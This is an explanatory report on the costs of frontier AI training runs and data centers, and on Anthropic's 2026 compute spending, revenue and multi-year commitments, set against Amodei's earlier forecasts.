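Much less is known about the runs of OpenAI, xAI and Google. Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though McCandlish conceded that it cannot see their figures. If so, OpenAI probably used more computing than Anthropic to reach a similar level. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4 on Anthropic's internal capability index, against 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, although Anthropic tested its own model under more favorable conditions. Even with two or three times as much computing, a run at OpenAI would still cost far less than $10 billion. For xAI, a commenter on *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* judged that the RL stage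 of Grok 4, its 2025 model, used almost as much computing as pretraining, and that the same was possibly true of OpenAI's GPT-5. This comparison does not show how much either stage cost.

### Why runs grew less than Amodei expected

Kaplan's explanation is that most of the growth in what models can do has come from better algorithms. He argued that progress has been so fast that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even if it put no limits on its own research. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 described his argument and the charts behind it in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a pretraining loss of 0.279. Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, reached 0.243, and Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, reached 0.237.

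OpenAI's pretraining losses support the same conclusion. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyzes the losses OpenAI published for 13 models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Larger runs also reduce loss, so the trend alone doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from bigger budgets. But *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a member of METR, the evaluation group that published the analysis, who thought efficiency accounted for a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. Progress on capability tests has not sped up nearly as much as the fall in loss.

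RL gave companies another way to improve a model without paying for a larger pretraining run. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning models o1 and o3 have nearly the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI pretrained to a much better loss of 0.876, scores 137, below both reasoning models. These results gave companies good reason in early 2025 to spend additional money on RL.

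This saving was partly temporary, as Amodei had expected. Once RL uses as much computing as pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL computing makes the whole run more than five times as expensive. If the comment about Grok 4 is right, xAI was using nearly as much computing for RL as for pretraining in 2025.

A larger model costs more to run as well as to train, so a company with heavy traffic may prefer to train a smaller model for longer than the scaling laws recommend. Nesov suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI both do this by continuing the pretraining of existing models, and he guesses that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5.0 with more training. If so, the full cost of Fable 5.2 includes the earlier run, which makes it harder to define what counts as one training run.

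Experiments compete with final training runs for the same chips. Kaplan still called computing perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because testing ideas, generating synthetic data and running RL all take large amounts of it. Anthropic alone has thousands of RL environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practice. A company can therefore spend very large sums on compute even if its final runs are cheap.

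### Whether the savings went into larger runs

Amodei wrote in January 2025 that companies use all their efficiency gains to make smarter models. Anthropic's models did become much smarter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 140 on the company's index, and Fable 5.2 scored 179. That improvement would be possible on a steady budget, but the forecast required the budget for a single run to grow about tenfold in two years.

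For most models, the budget did not grow that much. If "a few tens of millions" means roughly $20 million to $50 million for Sonnet, and most of the 2026 models cost less than $140 million, the increase is at most sevenfold. It is probably smaller, since many of those models cost well under $140 million. Growth is harder to judge for the largest models. If Fable 5.0 cost $0.4 billion, it was near the bottom of the range Amodei gave in November 2024 for models already finished or in training, $1 billion within a factor of three. Either spending on the largest runs had barely changed in a year and a half or, more likely, his $1 billion was partly or wholly the cost of a cluster, which would make the forecast's starting point too high for a single run.

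The older trend fits the guesses better. At the growth rate that Cottier and colleagues measured, the most expensive run would have cost about $0.7 billion in mid-2026. The guesses for Fable and Mythos are on either side of that figure. However, the guesses use rental prices, and both might fall below the trend if they were calculated with Cottier and colleagues' method.

Anthropic has also used some of its efficiency gains to make a smaller model. Opus 5.5 came out three months after Fable 5 and is in a smaller model class, yet it has a lower loss and scores 177.4 on the index against Fable 5's 169.9. Nesov attributes the improvement to new compute multipliers worth about 3x. With those, a model as good as Fable 5.0 would need 10^26 FLOP instead of 3 × 10^26, and the run would cost about $280 million less. Anthropic could put that money into a larger run, as Amodei's argument implies, or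 into experiments and more frequent releases. Its charts show five releases since April 2026 and unreleased internal models from August, September and November. The last two internal models outscore every released Claude model.

Amodei's argument holds much better for the quality of models than for the size of runs. His case for export controls may still hold, since a company with more chips can run more experiments and find more multipliers. But he predicted $10 billion runs from falling costs on the assumption that the savings were best spent on the final run, and by late 2026 his own chief science officer no longer thought they had to be spent there.

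### The delay to January 2027

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the trained parameters that a thief could copy. He said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from reinforcement learning, pretraining and model serving to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

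The six-week delay means that Anthropic will not begin its next generation in 2026, when Amodei had thought costs might pass $10 billion. If pretraining starts in January and takes three months, it will end around April 2027. RL and safety testing come after that, so a release before the middle of the year looks unlikely. The delay makes little difference to whether a $100 billion run happens in 2027, because Nesov's guess for the cost of this model is only $2 billion.

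Safety commitments could delay later runs for longer. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that companies agree on limits for pretraining loss and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan objected to relying on loss alone, partly because a company that reached the limit could instead train a smaller model with much more RL, which he considers riskier. Under either man's approach, a developer that could afford a $10 billion run might still have to wait to start it.

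## What clusters cost in 2025 and 2026, and who pays

If Amodei's November 2024 figures referred to clusters, his forecast for 2026 was too cautious. He thought costs might pass $10 billion that year, but the largest data center probably cost more than that by late 2025.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the hardware for xAI's Colossus in Memphis, the largest AI supercomputer as of March 2025, cost $7 billion. Epoch AI estimates that by October Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta had the computing power of 370,000 H100s. Epoch's estimates for a newer site imply a price of about $32,000 per H100's worth of capacity. At that price, Fairwater Atlanta would have cost about $12 billion.

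Cottier (2026), in *The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled*, found that the record had doubled every seven months since August 2024:

2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3 per year

The computing power a dollar buys grows 1.3-fold a year, so a 3.3-fold annual rise in capacity multiplies the cost by about 2.5 each year. The cost of the hardware used for earlier models grew at the same rate.

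### The largest sites

The largest site in December 2026 was Colossus 2, also in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI, the company formed by the merger of SpaceX and xAI. In August, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimated that the site had cost $35.8 billion and had the computing power of 1.1 million H100s, with 946 megawatts for its computing hardware. In November it ranked second to New Carlisle, the Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic, which had 1,037 megawatts. By early December Colossus 2 was ahead again with 1,246 megawatts, according to TMTPost's *马斯克：Colossus 2数据中心IT电力容量将在约30天内翻倍*. At the August estimate of about $38 million per megawatt, that capacity would cost about $47 billion.

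Multiplying power by the same price gives a rough cost for each of the largest planned sites. The sizes and dates below come from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

| Site | User | Planned power | Completion | Cost at $38 million per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,531 MW | 2027 | $58 billion |
| Meta Hyperion | Meta | 1,632 MW | 2028 | $62 billion |
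| Stargate New Mexico | OpenAI | 1,750 MW | 2028 | $66 billion |
| New Carlisle | Anthropic | 1,925 MW | 2028 | $73 billion |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | OpenAI, Microsoft | 2,263 MW | 2028 | $86 billion |

Under these plans, no single site would reach $100 billion in 2027, though the largest would come fairly close in 2028. These cost estimates could be too low, because newer chips pack more computing power into each megawatt and may cost more. Pricing Hyperion by its computing power, assuming a 1.3x yearly improvement, gives about $80 billion instead of $62 billion. Epoch also expects only about 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

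Colossus 2 could get there sooner. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote in early December that the site's power capacity would double in about 30 days. That would bring it to about 2.5 gigawatts, compared with the 1,531 megawatts Epoch had projected for early 2027. A site that size would cost roughly $94 billion once filled with chips. Power can be ready well before the chips are, so it is uncertain when a cluster of that size would be working. But SpaceX plans to build 10 gigawatts of computing in 2027, and analysts quoted in Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute* consider that target realistic. A $100 billion site in 2027 is possible, but it depends on SpaceX meeting its own schedule.

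### One site and one run

A data center is not always a cluster in Amodei's sense. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they are close together, usually within 10 kilometers, and share an owner or operator. The buildings may not be networked together, and several customers may share a site. Three companies use Colossus 2, the largest site of 2026, so none of them gets all of the site's chips.

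If one company did use all of Colossus 2 for a three-month run, the run would cost about $2.9 billion under the four-year rule. Doubling the site would raise that to $5.9 billion. A $10 billion run would occupy the doubled site for about five months, and the owner could not rent those chips to anyone else during that time.

The price of a cluster also doesn't show how well its chips are used. According to Parekh in *AI*, Colossus 1 reportedly ran at 11 percent of its peak while xAI trained its Grok models there, compared with more than 40 percent at other companies. A cluster running at 11 percent takes almost four times as long to complete the same run as one running at 40 percent.

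### What Anthropic and OpenAI spend

Anthropic had to publish its accounts in October 2026 because it planned to sell shares on the stock market. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reported spending of $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year, against revenue of $16.3 billion. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) notes that the company spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone.

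Epoch's estimate for all of 2025 was $6.8 billion, as quoted in Awesome Capital's *compute costs more than talent in ai* (2026). You estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

OpenAI still spends more than Anthropic. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple the 2025 amount, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Anthropic will spend about $29 billion on computing in 2026 if its fourth-quarter spending matches the third quarter's. Google and Meta are harder to compare because they use many of their chips for advertising, recommendations and, in Google's case, cloud customers.

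Part of the recent rise in Anthropic's computing costs reflects higher prices. In the third quarter the company spent $5.0 billion on short-term capacity, which it said cost "significantly more than comparable compute" under its multi-year contracts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes this explanation from an amended filing of 2 November. A company can therefore spend much more on computing without getting proportionally more chips.

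The bill is a poor guide to the cost of a run. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving customers in the first half of 2026, which would leave at most $6.5 billion for research, experiments and training. A run of 10^26 FLOP, at about $140 million, would be roughly 2 percent of this remainder, and Nesov's supposed $0.4 billion run for Fable 5.0 would be 6 percent. Guessing that a third of the remainder went into one final run would give $2.2 billion, about fifteen times the cost of a 10^26 FLOP run.

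### Anthropic's commitments

The press reported much larger sums after the October filing, because Anthropic had signed contracts for many years of computing. Published totals differed by hundreds of billions of dollars.

| Source | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Parekh, September | $517 billion | A count by The Information, made before the filing |
| Forlini, 26 October | $542–567 billion | $417 billion of contracts starting in 2026 or 2027, plus $125–150 billion starting between 2028 and 2031 |
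| Kahn, 26 October | $475–750 billion | Cloud contracts alone, or with chip leases |
| Mowshowitz, 28 October | About $800 billion | All compute commitments |
| Rijo, 3 November | $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases |
| EconoTimes, 14 November | $900.9 billion | The same, from a later amendment |

Parekh worked from press reports, while the October totals all came from the same document. Those totals differed because Anthropic had described its contracts in several places and writers added up different ones. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) leaves out $125.2 billion of rent for Anthropic Direct, a program in which partners build and manage data centers and Anthropic leases the computing equipment. Including that rent raises the total to between $667 billion and $692 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) evidently counts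 more of the agreements.

Anthropic settled the question in November by publishing a single total. Some of the increase came from new or revised deals. For example, Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in a week.

Anthropic may not end up paying the full $895.4 billion. About $213.8 billion of it comes from agreements that Anthropic or its partners can end, or that depend on conditions such as a partner raising the money to build, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026).

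The payments stretch over nearly two decades. By the later count, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Almost all the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045. The commitments average about $117 billion a year from late 2027 to the end of 2030, so Anthropic may spend $100 billion a year on computing by about 2028, even if no single training run or site has cost that much.

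### Why investors paid

Amodei explained the economics in August 2025 on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by Stripe co-founder John Collison. He described a hypothetical company that trains a model for $100 million in 2023 and earns $200 million from it in 2024. In 2024 it also trains a $1 billion model, which earns $2 billion in 2025. That year, the company spends $10 billion on the next model.

| Year | Revenue from the previous model | Cost of training the next model | Result for the company |
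|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | None | $100 million | –$100 million |
| 2024 | $200 million | $1 billion | –$800 million |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | –$8 billion |

The company loses more each year, although every model that has been on sale has earned back twice its training cost. If a model costs C and earns r times its cost, and the next model costs g times as much, the company's result for the year is:

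C × (r − g)

In Amodei's example r is 2 and g is 10, so the company loses 8C. It would break even if the next model cost only twice as much, and it would make a profit if costs stopped growing. Investors are therefore paying for the growth in training costs, and must believe the next model will sell as well as the last. One failed model at the $10 billion stage would wipe out the profit on all the earlier ones. The example leaves out salaries and the cost of serving customers.

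The accounts don't confirm the argument directly, because Anthropic did not break down its profits by model. But its losses were much smaller than the example suggests. The imaginary company loses four times its revenue in both 2024 and 2025. Anthropic's operating losses in the first nine months of 2026 were $1.26 billion, or about 4 percent of its $33.2 billion revenue, and it made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Revenue for the nine months was about thirteen times what it had been a year earlier, while the computing bill was a little over four times as large.

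The result also holds when the research behind the models is counted along with the final training runs. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue exceeded that quarter's whole computing bill by about $7 billion. This is more than the $6.5 billion or less that went into research and training in the first half, although salaries and other costs took most of that $7 billion. The company's reported net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half is misleading here. Mowshowitz explains that the loss arose because Anthropic's rising share price increased the accounting value of notes it had issued to investors, and that cash flow for the period was positive, at $3.9 billion.

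### If growth comes late

In February 2026 Amodei told Patel why Anthropic was not buying even more computing. If revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it could reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027, and a company that trusted this trend would order computing to match. But if the growth came just a year late, the company would owe $1 trillion, have revenue of perhaps $100 billion, and go bankrupt.

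Amodei had described the same choice at the DealBook Summit in December 2025. A company has to order capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring in, and if it orders too little, it loses customers to competitors. He said Anthropic planned around a low-growth case, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts. Because of that caution, Anthropic had to rent the expensive short-term capacity when demand exceeded supply in 2026. It also agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year, more than twice what it had spent on all its computing in 2025, for all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2.

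Kahn objects that the risk remains because Anthropic's obligations are fixed while its revenue can fall. Anthropic may have to pay for some capacity even if nobody uses it. About 80 percent of its first-half revenue came from businesses that pay according to use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. By June, customers had signed contracts for about $10.8 billion of future revenue, only 15 percent of the computing payments due in the year after September.

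So far, though, existing customers have greatly increased their spending. Rijo reports a net revenue retention of about 900 percent, which means they were spending around nine times as much as a year before. But revenue growth slowed from about 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, calculated that revenue had barely grown between July and September. This is consistent with reported figures, since third-quarter revenue works out at $68 billion a year, only slightly above the annual rate of $65 billion that You and Bye (2026) cite for the end of July in *An update on AI’s most important number*. Mowshowitz thinks growth probably picked up again in the fourth quarter.

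Anthropic's own figures provide a rough test of Amodei's warning. If revenue stayed at $68 billion a year, computing payments in the first twelve months would exceed it by about $3 billion. Other costs were running at about $22 billion a year, excluding a non-cash charge for donations, so the company would have to draw about $25 billion from the $131 billion that Mowshowitz says it had on hand. A one-year delay in revenue growth would therefore hurt Anthropic but not bankrupt it.

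A longer stall would be much more dangerous. At the average commitments for late 2027 to 2030, the yearly shortfall would rise to about $71 billion, and the money would run out in early 2029. The planned share sale would delay that by less than a year, since Anthropic would raise between $56 billion and $63 billion before fees from its own shares at the price range in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Canceling some of the $213.8 billion in conditional agreements would help more. To meet these commitments comfortably, with computing at 58 percent of revenue as in the third quarter, Anthropic would need about $200 billion of revenue a year, three times its current level.

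Other companies share the risk, because Anthropic's suppliers are also among its lenders and shareholders. Forlini lists potential financing of $42 billion from the chipmaker Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Amazon has also invested $8.0 billion through convertible notes, and its credit facility for Anthropic becomes available as Amazon delivers computing, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The companies that own the data centers have stretched their finances too. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that combined capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026.
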